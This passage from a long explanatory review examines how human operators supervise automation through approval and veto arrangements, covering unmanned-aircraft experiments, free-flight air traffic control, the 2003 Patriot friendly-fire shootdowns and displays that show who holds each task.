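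For the veto group, Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency, and Cummings and Mitchell see a possible case of automation bias. The operators seemed to regard firing as the computer's job and route planning as their own. They correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these and removed the target from the plan for the other eight. The researchers take this as a sign that these operators understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes. The operators may also have removed targets simply because they could change the plan as soon as the order arrived.

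The veto box also did not show that the target had been removed from the mission, which made a strike wrong. It named the target, but the removal order was in the chat window on another part of the screen, so an operator who had missed the order would see no reason in the box to object. This is a weakness of one design, and a box displaying "removed from mission at 12:04" might have produced different results.

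Cummings and Mitchell conclude that veto may be unsuitable where a wrong automatic action has very serious consequences, as with weapons, and more suitable for missions such as reconnaissance. The eight strikes are too few to establish this. The better argument for their advice is that under veto the system can release a weapon if the operator is inattentive for a moment.

### Approval and veto compared directly

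Heath Ruff and colleagues tested both approval and veto in two experiments with up to four simulated unmanned aircraft, published in 2002 and 2004. According to Cummings and Mitchell, approval produced better performance and situation awareness than manual control or veto in the 2002 experiment. In the 2004 experiment there was no difference. Both experiments had the flaw described earlier of using a single level of automation for the whole aircraft.

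Cummings and Mitchell contrast Ruff's first result with MAUVE, where they treat the advice group as the nearest equivalent to approval. The comparison is loose because advice operators received suggestions about deadlines, which the computer did not carry out, and fired every weapon by hand. Their poor scores are evidence about the effects of a distracting forecast, but provide little evidence about what happens when a computer asks permission to fire.

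Other researchers asked what else might affect the choice between approval and veto. In *The Effect of Level of Automation and Number of UAVs*, Wasson, Liu and colleagues (2007) investigated how many aircraft one person should supervise under each. Reynolds's (2009) Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, considered the operator's background as well as the automation strategy.

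The number of aircraft could change the ranking of approval and veto. If each aircraft makes one proposal a minute and the operator needs six seconds to judge it, four aircraft take up 24 seconds of every minute, which is manageable under either arrangement. Twelve would take up 72 seconds, so the operator could not judge at least one proposal in six. Under approval those proposals lapse, and under veto they go ahead unexamined. An experiment with a few aircraft and a practised operator might therefore show no difference between the two arrangements. A busier experiment would show a large difference, whose direction would depend on how many of the proposals were wrong.

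### Intervening only in exceptions

In the 1990s aviation planners proposed "free flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would stop directing every flight and intervene only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined what this would demand of a controller.

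The proposal is a looser form of veto than the one in MAUVE. Aircraft carry on unless the controller steps in, but there is no box announcing each manoeuvre or countdown showing the time left to stop it, so the controller has to notice unprompted that there is something to stop.

Dekker and Woods distinguish between anomalies and exceptions that a controller might discover. An anomaly is a disturbance in the traffic, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception is a judgement that the people handling the disturbance are not coping, or soon won't be. Software can measure the distance between two aircraft fairly easily, but telling whether the pilots have seen each other and are about to turn is much harder.

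Since free flight did not exist, the researchers invented incidents that could happen under it. They gave four experienced controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher mock pages from future rulebooks and asked them to solve each incident together. The group worked with maps and still pictures of a radar screen, with no strict time limit.

In one incident, two streams of traffic cross and an aircraft loses its radio just after reporting that it is starting to climb. Its altitude reporting also fails, so nobody on the ground knows how high it is. The crew might land at the aircraft's home base, which is on its route, or at the nearest suitable airport, and the participants disagreed about which the crew would choose.

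One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming traffic and spacing it five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space required. The group then considered letting pilots keep control but having them announce every manoeuvre, which would overwhelm the controller with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would leave them mixed with others that were still choosing their own paths. A general warning would be little help because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another said the incoming pilots probably had a better view of the silent aircraft than the controllers did.

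### The double bind

The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each. Dekker and Woods argue that these decisions constrain one another and leave the controller with no good moment to act:

1. At the start there is little evidence. The controller can't tell which aircraft the problem will affect or whether their pilots will solve it.
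2. An early intervention therefore has to be broad, covering every aircraft that might be involved.
3. A broad intervention slows traffic, adds to the controller's work and takes authority from pilots who may see no reason for it. With so little evidence, the controller can hardly justify these costs, and so waits.
4. Waiting produces evidence but uses up time, and the situation may get worse.
5. By the time the need is clear, the controller can instruct only a few aircraft and has to give them detailed orders. The others nearby are still managing themselves, a mixture that the controllers thought could make matters worse.

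Experience may not help controllers learn when to intervene. A controller who intervenes late and thinks it was a close call will probably intervene sooner next time. But after a successful early intervention, the controller can't tell whether it was necessary. The controller may come to see early interventions as wasteful and wait longer, until the next close call.

Dekker and Woods found a similar pattern in a 1976 report on Hoogovens, a Dutch steel mill. Supervisors could see little of what the new automatic controls were doing. They didn't know how their own actions would interact with the controls' attempts to correct a fault, and they often left faults to escalate.

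The air traffic study is good evidence that the dilemma can arise, because experienced professionals faced it even when they had time to talk. It can't show how often controllers would face it in practice or how often they would intervene too late. Dekker and Woods also claim that training cannot remove the dilemma. This is plausible, because training doesn't give controllers evidence that isn't available yet, but the study couldn't test the claim because its participants were new to the rules.

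### Which remedies would help

Dekker and Woods argue that adding an alarm, such as one that sounds when two aircraft come within a certain distance of each other, only moves the dilemma into the software, because somebody still has to choose the distance. If it is large, the alarm sounds before there is good reason to act, and if it is small, the controller has to take over in the middle of a crisis. An alarm can still help a controller who would otherwise not notice the problem, but it does not reduce the drawbacks of intervening early or the difficulty of intervening late.

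They would prefer automation that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep the situation under control. A controller could see that the software was finding fewer and fewer safe routes, ask why, and step in before none were left. This would ease the dilemma by giving the controller evidence earlier. It also addresses the right question, which is whether whoever is in charge is coping. It would not have shown where the silent aircraft was going, but it could have shown how the surrounding traffic was faring.

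Dekker and Woods did not test such a display, and the results from the MAUVE advice group are a reason for caution. Those operators performed worse with early warnings of trouble because they could not judge which warnings deserved attention. A report of increasing difficulty would have to show how certain the prediction was and how soon the controller needed to act.

Another remedy is to make early intervention less disruptive. In one session, controllers suggested that it would be easier to tell all aircraft to avoid a certain area than to give each one its own route. Pilots keep most of their freedom, and the controller can reopen the area if the problem disappears. Because this measure is mild and reversible, it needs less evidence than a full takeover. It looks like the most promising remedy, but it works best when the controller knows roughly where the trouble is. If an aircraft's height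 and destination are both unknown, the closed area might have to be so large that closing it would be as disruptive as a takeover.

### When a veto window is long enough

To stop an action, the operator must notice the announcement, understand what is about to happen, decide whether to allow it and carry out the veto. All four steps must fit inside the window $W$:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} \le W$$

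These times vary from one occasion to the next, so a window that is long enough on average will still often be too short. Suppose that an operator who hasn't yet noticed an announcement is equally likely to notice it at any moment, after $m$ seconds on average, and that the other three steps take a fixed $r$ seconds. If the window is longer than $r$, the chance of a timely veto is

$$P = 1 - e^{-(W-r)/m}$$

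The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Window | Average time to notice | Time for the other three steps | Chance of a timely veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 83% |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 24 seconds | 45% |
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 55% |

In the top row, the four steps take 22 seconds on average, well within the window, but the operator is still too late one time in six. An inattentive operator has little better than an even chance of acting in time, even if the window is doubled.

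In MAUVE, noticing a problem often seemed to be the slowest step. Mitchell and colleagues divided the time aircraft spent waiting according to whether the operator was working on that aircraft's problem, busy with another aircraft, or unaware that anything was wrong. Unawareness accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. One operator took nearly five minutes to realise that an aircraft had stopped following its plan, ten times as long as the veto window. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated that such lapses reduce the number of aircraft one person can handle by 36%, even under veto.

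A sound and a prominent position on the screen can help the operator notice sooner. The Shannon controllers, who heard a beep and had nothing else to answer, completed all four steps in five or six seconds. But when several windows are open at once, the operator may have to finish with one before looking at the next, and a window that would be long enough by itself becomes too short.

Operators take longer to understand an announcement that omits a key fact. For example, a MAUVE operator who saw a familiar target in the veto box had to remember a message in the chat window or go back and look for it.

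Operators can decide quickly when a rule settles the matter, such as "Never fire on a target that the orders have removed." The free-flight controllers had no such rule, and more time did not help them agree because the information they wanted did not exist yet. A longer veto window helps only if useful evidence will arrive before it closes, or if the operator may stop the action without first proving it wrong.

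Intervening can take one click or many minutes. The MAUVE veto box cancelled an action directly, while a free-flight controller might have to contact each aircraft in turn. At ten seconds a call, instructing six aircraft takes a minute, and the first has begun to turn before the controller calls the last. The veto also has to take effect before the commit point. If a countdown runs until the moment of firing but the cancel signal takes three seconds to reach the aircraft, the operator has three seconds less to veto than the screen shows.

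Designers can lengthen the veto window by making the system act later or announce its action sooner. If it acts later, it may miss the opportunity, since a MAUVE aircraft had only 20 seconds to fire. If it announces sooner, it has to forecast further ahead, and the orders may change after the operator has looked at the announcement and decided not to veto it.

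## Missile crews and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A missile crew can do little to lengthen a veto window, because the time available depends on how soon the incoming missile will arrive. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. The shootdowns killed three airmen.

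### What the computer decides and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station, where the crew sits with the computer that directs the weapons. Several batteries answer to a battalion command post, where a tactical director and an assistant oversee the air battle. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army manual, the radar detects and tracks an object, and the computer processes the track. Once the object counts as hostile, the computer can send a launch command.

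Two judgements, classification and identification, come before any shot. Classification determines what kind of object has been detected, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and the software relies heavily on how the object flies. Identification determines whose it is. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends out a radio query and a friendly aircraft replies with a code.

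The software also works out which hostile objects to engage first and shows the result to the operators. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, another Army manual, the system waits for the operator's command in semi-automatic mode and carries out the engagement itself in automatic mode. The operator's role is therefore approval in semi-automatic mode and veto in automatic mode. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan put the veto window at about 15 seconds in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so the commit point comes some time after launch.

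Changing the engagement mode does not give the crew a new way to check the classification. If the screen shows a ballistic missile and the crew cannot verify this, they have as little basis for approving a launch as for vetoing one.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience of Patriot as an engineering psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to direct each step. The Army left the war convinced that the automatic mode worked. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator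 can influence an engagement.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

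Several earlier failures had led to that symbol and that silence:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning told the aircrew about it.
- The battery could query the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
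- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they saw little of the wider air picture.

The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the software already counted the lack of a reply when it classified an object as a hostile missile. A crew that took the missing reply as confirmation of the symbol was counting the same fact twice.

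Accounts differ on whether the crew approved this launch or failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests approval. Cummings and colleagues say Patriot was typically in automatic mode and that people believed problems with that mode had caused the friendly-fire incidents, which would mean the crew had a veto and did not use it. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but in the board's usage, "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to the battalion, regardless of who fires.

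The board had witness statements, so its wording deserves more weight, and approval seems more likely. The accounts may be partly compatible, though. Hawley mentions an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a battery might have fired automatically at those but waited for consent before firing at an anti-radiation missile. In either mode, the crew would have faced the same symbol and the same silence, and nothing on the screen would have contradicted either.

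### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. This turned veto into an improvised form of approval. But crews now gave consent by making the launchers ready, which sounds like preparation rather than permission to fire.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. On this account, he unknowingly approved a launch, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was available.

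The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, it deliberately approved the firing. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC News story, quotes the same summary as saying that the command post ordered the battery to "launch status". That wording would fit Hawley's version better, but a rewritten article is a weak source for an exact phrase.

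Neither Hawley nor the Post reports how much time there was to decide. If the 15-second window applied, it would have started only once the launchers were ready. At that point, the director thought he still had a decision to make.

The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that the F/A-18 had been misclassified as a ballistic missile, which matches the Post's account. Ten years later he described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with no object behind it. In this later account, the interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found the jet. The difference matters for prevention because better classification criteria or a reliable IFF reply can correct the misclassification of a real aircraft, but a false track has no transponder to answer a query.

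It also affects how much evidence the second battery's report provided. According to the Central Command summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in 100 occasions. If the errors are independent, both radars will be wrong together once in 10,000. If one source of interference affects both, they could be wrong together as often as once in 100, in which case the second report would add nothing. Cummings and colleagues describe a known problem of this kind, in which batteries operating close together caused false targets on each other's screens.

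There was one more chance to stop the engagement after launch, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not using it. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that nobody would face disciplinary action.

### Why nobody stopped the launches

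In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews had come to trust the automation so completely. Hawley traced this trust to a chain of causes that began years before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out whether people could do it. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but the warnings were not included in training or procedures. Success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust the system without question. The Army trained crews in routines, which its own board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills", and put inexperienced people at key consoles.

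On this explanation, the crews supervised software they had no means of judging. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The crew is still formally in charge but has almost no effective authority.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put two other causes before automation. The first was the encrypted IFF system, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The second was the lack of a shared air picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board then turned to Patriot's largely automatic operation and to operators whose training had taught them to trust the software.

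These explanations mostly address different steps. Misclassification and missing IFF replies explain why the software presented a friendly aircraft as a target, while training and trust help explain why people accepted it. The British board's evidence on the Tornado covers both. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the misclassification. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This supports Hawley, because crews learned to engage early. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might not survive the wait. Better training could have made this crew more suspicious of the symbol, but they also needed some evidence to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

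Hawley's explanation fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, if his account of the order is right. A director who understood the automatic mode would have known what "ready" meant. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on that mode and the shootdowns supported his warning. Two incidents are also little evidence for a theory about training, especially since crews with the same training correctly engaged nine missiles.

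### A rare error among thousands of flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. If $N_f$ is the number of friendly flights, $q$ the chance that Patriot engages any one of them, and $N_m$ the number of enemy missiles engaged, the share of engagements aimed at friends is

$$\frac{N_f\,q}{N_f\,q + N_m} = \frac{2}{2 + 9} \approx 18\%$$

Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft because real targets were so scarce. Halving the error rate would still leave one in ten. With 900 enemy missiles and the same two errors, the share would be about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board similarly says that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. The error rate used here is a simplification because it counts each flight as one chance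 of error, though many batteries could each have observed the same aircraft.

The 18% does not measure how well the crews rejected false targets, because the number they rejected is missing. There were certainly more false targets than the two that led to shootdowns. In an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Riggs, a reporter who was with a Patriot unit, describes friendly aircraft and empty sky appearing on the screens as incoming missiles. On one occasion the warning came from outside the crew, when a representative of the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran into the command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

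### What the Army and Air Force changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists new radios and software, and Hawley describes changes to training. The effects in the table are inferences from what each change involved.

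| Change | Crew's information | Crew's time | Authority to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force permission for every launch | No more than before | Less, because the crew must wait for an answer | Moves from the battery to the Air Force |
| Satellite radio at battalion command posts | More, if the battery has a good link to its battalion | No more than before | Unchanged |
| Software that identifies and classifies objects better | More reliable labels | No more than before | Unchanged |
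| Training in how to query the system's labels | Better use of existing data | No more than before | Unchanged |

None of these changes gave crews more time. The Air Force's rule protected friendly aircraft by requiring crews to hold fire unless they received permission, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain it. In his view, the rule took Patriot out of combat. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested against one. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

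The radios addressed a real weakness, but perhaps not the one that mattered most for the Tornado. They improved the battalion's link to higher command, which helps only if the information then reaches the crew, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was poorly connected to its own battalion. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. These would let pilots discover a failed transponder before a missile crew had to interpret a missing IFF reply.

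The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions. Their ability to use that control depends largely on their training, which Hawley thinks has improved in content but is still too short. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn that the system can be wrong. But he writes that the Army still moves people on before they become proficient, and that similar errors still occur in operational tests, particularly when events don't follow the script.

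## Displays that show who holds each task

On Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director thought he still had a decision to make when the computer was about to fire by itself. He was wrong about who held the task. A display that shows the owner of each task at all times is one way to prevent this mistake, which can happen in two directions:

| Who holds the task | Who the operator thinks holds it | Likely result |
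|---|---|---|
| Operator | System | Nobody does the task |
| System | Operator | Both act and get in each other's way, or the system acts before the operator has decided |

The top row covers the driver who doesn't notice that the car has handed back the steering, and the bottom row covers the tactical director.

### What the display has to answer

An ownership display has to show who holds each task and who may reassign it. If the system guesses what the operator is doing, the display has to show those guesses too.

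A single name cannot always show who holds a task, because a person and the automation may share it. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army helicopter system of the 1990s, allowed for several ways of sending a "spot report", a short message about enemy forces. Miller and Hannen (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, list three: the copilot sends it alone, the automation sends it after the copilot's final approval, or the automation sends it alone. The label "automation" would fit both the second and the third, but in the second the report waits for the copilot's approval. A copilot who mistook the second for the third could leave the report unsent.

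A display that shows only who currently holds each task doesn't show who may reassign it. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to tasks. By that definition, two systems with the same owner for every task can have different levels of automation if one of them lets only the operator reassign tasks.

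Automation is called adaptive when the system changes how much it does, and adaptable when the operator makes the change. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a US Air Force experiment that compared the two in a simulation of several unmanned aircraft. When participants set the level of automation for image analysis themselves, they did slightly better at a separate task of spotting changes, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps operators alert but also takes effort.

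In that experiment, highly extraverted participants chose a setting that gave them a veto, while less extraverted participants chose one that required their approval. The display therefore has to show the current setting, because an operator who takes over a colleague's console can't assume that staying silent will have the same effect as it did on the last shift.

A system that reassigns tasks by itself can also hand one back at the wrong time. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, discuss systems that use body sensors to detect when an operator is overloaded. The system's help also changes the sensor readings. An operator may look relaxed because the automation is doing most of the work, and if the system treats this as spare capacity, it may return more work than the operator can handle. Miller and Dorneich recommend that such systems also track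 the tasks themselves.

The system acts on its guesses about the operator. If the display shows those guesses, the operator can correct a wrong one once. Otherwise, the operator sees only the effects, such as a map that zooms in for no obvious reason, and has to undo each one.

An accurate ownership label shows an operator's duties, but not how much influence they actually have. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the ResQu model to control room operators and includes a case in which the automation fully determines the operator's actions. The operator's causal responsibility is then zero, though an ownership display could still correctly name them as the task's holder.

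### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was an $80 million programme to build an "associate" for the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter. Miller and Dorneich describe an associate as automation that is competent enough to start work by itself but serves the crew's goals and, wherever feasible, acts with their authorisation.

Part of the associate rearranged the cockpit displays to suit whatever the crew was doing, which it had to work out for itself:

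1. Before take-off, the mission plan goes into the computer as a network of tasks, with conditions that start and complete each one.
2. In flight, sensor data and the pilots' actions start and complete tasks. For example, detecting an unexpected enemy starts "actions on contact", a set of responses to a threat.
3. Sensors miss some threats, such as small arms fire, so the software also compares the pilots' behaviour with templates of known plans. Evasive flying, swinging the weapons round and certain radio calls together suggest that the crew has met an enemy.
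4. When the list of active tasks changes, the software works out a new layout. It may change the page on a screen, replace route markings on the map with threat symbols, move a pop-up window or zoom the map.

A wrong inference at step 3 can therefore remove information the pilots need. For example, a crew that intends to fly on past a threat may lose the navigation symbols for the route ahead.

The designers put four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel so that pilots could see and correct these inferences. Each button showed a line of text. The texts below are illustrations based on a scenario that Miller and Hannen describe, and the ratings come from the simulator test.

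| What the button showed | Example text | Average usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The current phase of the mission | Actions on contact | 4.4 |
| The pilot's highest-priority task | Evasive manoeuvre | 4.3 |
| The copilot's highest-priority task | Sensor scan | 4.3 |
| The associate's highest-priority task | Spot report | 4.0 |

A pilot could press the buttons to override the inferred task and enter another. Miller and Dorneich compare this to telling a human copilot, in effect, that the pilot is not planning an attack and does not want help with one. Pilots using earlier associate systems generally had to give their instructions on the ground, before the mission.

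The buttons handled the system's guesses about the crew well, but they didn't fully show who held each task. They showed only the most important task for each party, so a less important task that nobody was doing might not appear. They also didn't show who was allowed to reassign a task. The software took its options for dividing work between the crew and the automation from a list approved in advance.

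### What the simulator test measured

Four crews of two pilots flew the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in February and March 1998, after about 25 hours of training per pilot. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more. They used the associate in half of the scenarios and half of the missions, and flew the rest with the same advanced sensors and equipment but without the associate. The pilots filled in questionnaires after their last full mission in each condition.

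Pilots rated the buttons highly on a scale where 4 meant "of considerable use" and 5 meant "extremely useful", though some complained that they had received too little training in using them. They also thought the software was fairly good at inferring what they were doing, although in this test it inferred only one task, actions on contact. On average, pilots said it "frequently" started that task when it should. They rated false alarms, when they meant to continue past the threat, as occurring between "seldom" and "now and then". Miller and Hannen wanted the software to get better at telling actions on contact from a deliberate attack. The two are easy to confuse because a crew that plans an attack does many of the same things as a crew that stumbles on an enemy.

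Miller and Hannen do not report how often pilots pressed the buttons to correct an inference. They report only pilots' estimates of how often they overrode or corrected four other functions, which chose pages, selected symbols, placed windows and adjusted the map. The average fell between "seldom" and "now and then", with fewer corrections for symbols. Pilots may have made few corrections because the software was usually right, or because they were busy and put up with its mistakes. To find out which, the researchers would have needed a log showing each inference, whether it was right, and whether the pilot corrected it.

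Miller and Hannen suggest that the buttons may have made pilots more willing to tolerate occasional mistakes. The questionnaires can't show whether pilots tolerated mistakes because they could fix them quickly, which would be a benefit, or left them uncorrected, which would be a form of overreliance.

They also take it as a sign of trust that all eight pilots left every display function on during the full missions, although the pilots could turn any function off on a settings page. This behaviour is better evidence than a rating. But the pilots had trained for two weeks on a system they were there to evaluate, and leaving a setting unchanged, like any other lack of response, may not mean trust.

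On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score fell from 57 points without the associate to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Pilots also rated their mission effectiveness a little over half a point higher on a five-point scale. Neither result can be attributed to the buttons specifically, because the comparison added the whole associate at once, including its planning tools and rearranged displays.

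The most important limitation is that the simulated associate never reassigned tasks. The designers had planned for it to divide work between the pilots and the automation, but they ran out of time and money before they could include this in the test. The pilots therefore rated the ownership display without being able to find out whether it would help them keep track of tasks that the software reassigned.

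The programme went on to make more than 90 test flights. Looking back in 2006, Miller and Dorneich offered some lessons as personal opinions. Pilots were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control it or at least override it. But people's preferences often changed after they had used an associate for even a short time, which is a reason for caution about preferences that designers collect early.

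Miller and Dorneich also consider an off switch too coarse. In the helicopter, for example, the settings page turned off a whole function, while a button corrected one inference and left the rest of the help in place. For systems that change the display, they list other options in which the user authorises a change, is notified before or after it happens, or can quickly return to the previous display. Authorising a change is approval, but advance notice amounts to a veto only if the user can still stop the change. A quick way back helps only if the user notices the change.

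### AIMS and its team language

The pilots' associate had to infer most of what the crew was doing. People and machines can instead state their roles explicitly, as they did in the Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS) for operators who control and monitor several unmanned vehicles.

AIMS is a delegation interface, in which the operator assigns work to the automation much as a manager assigns it to staff. Some of its developers had proposed the idea earlier in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007). That design would let operators change how much they delegated as their workload and the difficulty of the tasks changed, and would select the information each task required. In *Design and evaluation of the Adaptive Interface Management System (AIMS)*, Jacobs, Chabuk and colleagues (2012) estimated the effects of three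 levels of automated assistance. They concluded that more assistance would let one operator control more while keeping the workload manageable. Their estimates were analytical predictions of operators' performance, not measurements of it.

de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues (2013), in *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, describe the system's "mixed-initiative team model language". Mixed initiative means that either the person or the machine can take the lead. A statement of roles in such a language might be "Vehicle 2 searches the harbour; operator approves any change of route", though this example is an illustration and not a quotation from AIMS. A statement like this covers more than an owner's name, because it also tells the operator who has to agree to what.

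The study tested whether people understood the language and whether their trust in the automation was calibrated. According to its abstract, operators accurately remembered who was responsible for what and were well calibrated to the automation. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or details of the memory test or calibration measure, and it doesn't mention a comparison without the role statements. These results therefore don't show that the display helped, since the operators might have remembered the roles just as well from their training.

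"Accurate" is also hard to interpret without knowing what a poor operator would score. Suppose the system holds eight of ten tasks. Someone who answers "the system" every time gets 80% right without remembering anything. One way to correct for this is to measure how far the operator's accuracy $a$ exceeds the baseline $b$, as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

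With a baseline of 80%, an operator who gets 90% right has a corrected score of only 0.5.

A memory test can also miss the errors that matter most. If two of the ten tasks are reassigned during a mission, an operator who remembers the original list perfectly but notices neither change still scores 80%, despite being wrong about the two tasks that somebody might drop. This is a real concern with adaptive automation. In two of the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, the number and timing of automatic changes varied considerably between people and between trials, so operators could not have learned a fixed pattern in training.

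The other result in the abstract, calibrated trust, leaves open whether the operators would have stopped a particular wrong action.

### Separating the display from everything else

The evidence that operators lose track of the automation's settings is stronger than the evidence that an ownership display prevents this. In one Air Force experiment, participants assigned new imaging tasks to unmanned aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes. The researchers set the level of automation for each step to low or high. Participants completed both steps faster when the two settings were similar than when one was high and the other low. Participants also performed better with similar settings in a second experiment with a heavier workload.

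Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false assumption about how the automation is set up. If they are right, a clear label beside each task should help most when the settings are mixed. But switching between two ways of working may slow people down even when they know which one applies, and a label would not prevent that. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by adding labels and checking whether the disadvantage of mixed settings shrinks.

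The closest thing to a test of such a display compared how people supervised four unmanned vehicles with and without a timeline. The timeline showed each vehicle's missions as a coloured bar, and operators could assign a mission by dragging it onto a vehicle. Participants performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. They also did better on tasks that didn't involve the timeline, which Ruff and Calhoun take as a sign that it reduced workload overall.

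The improvement with the timeline supports putting scattered information in one place. However, the timeline showed which vehicle had which mission, not whether a person or a machine was responsible for a task. It also gave operators new controls and a view of the schedule, and either could explain the improvement.

A later display, the Task Manager, came closer to showing ownership. It summarised the priority, recency, assignment and completion of tasks for a team of operators who shared several unmanned vehicles. When its designers evaluated it, they found that important details of the vehicles' tasks were too hard to reach, as Frost, Ruff and Behymer report in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*. Operators evidently need more than the name of the person or vehicle assigned to a task, but this finding does not show how much the name itself helps.

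No published experiment seems to remove or vary the ownership display alone. Such an experiment would give two groups the same automation, tasks and changes of ownership, but show the owner's name to only one group. Both groups would need the same signals at each handover, because operators might learn what they need to know from a chime alone. A screen with separate ownership columns, like that of the air traffic control assistant CODA, would suit this experiment because researchers could blank out the columns and leave everything else in place.

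The researchers could then count how many tasks nobody did, how many the operator and the system both did, and how long operators took to act after a change. Distinguishing a 10% rate of missed changes from a 20% rate would take about 200 changes per group, by the same calculation as for the MAUVE strikes. With ten changes per participant, each group would need 20 people, whereas eight pilots tested the helicopter's buttons.

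## Telling the operator that a task has changed hands

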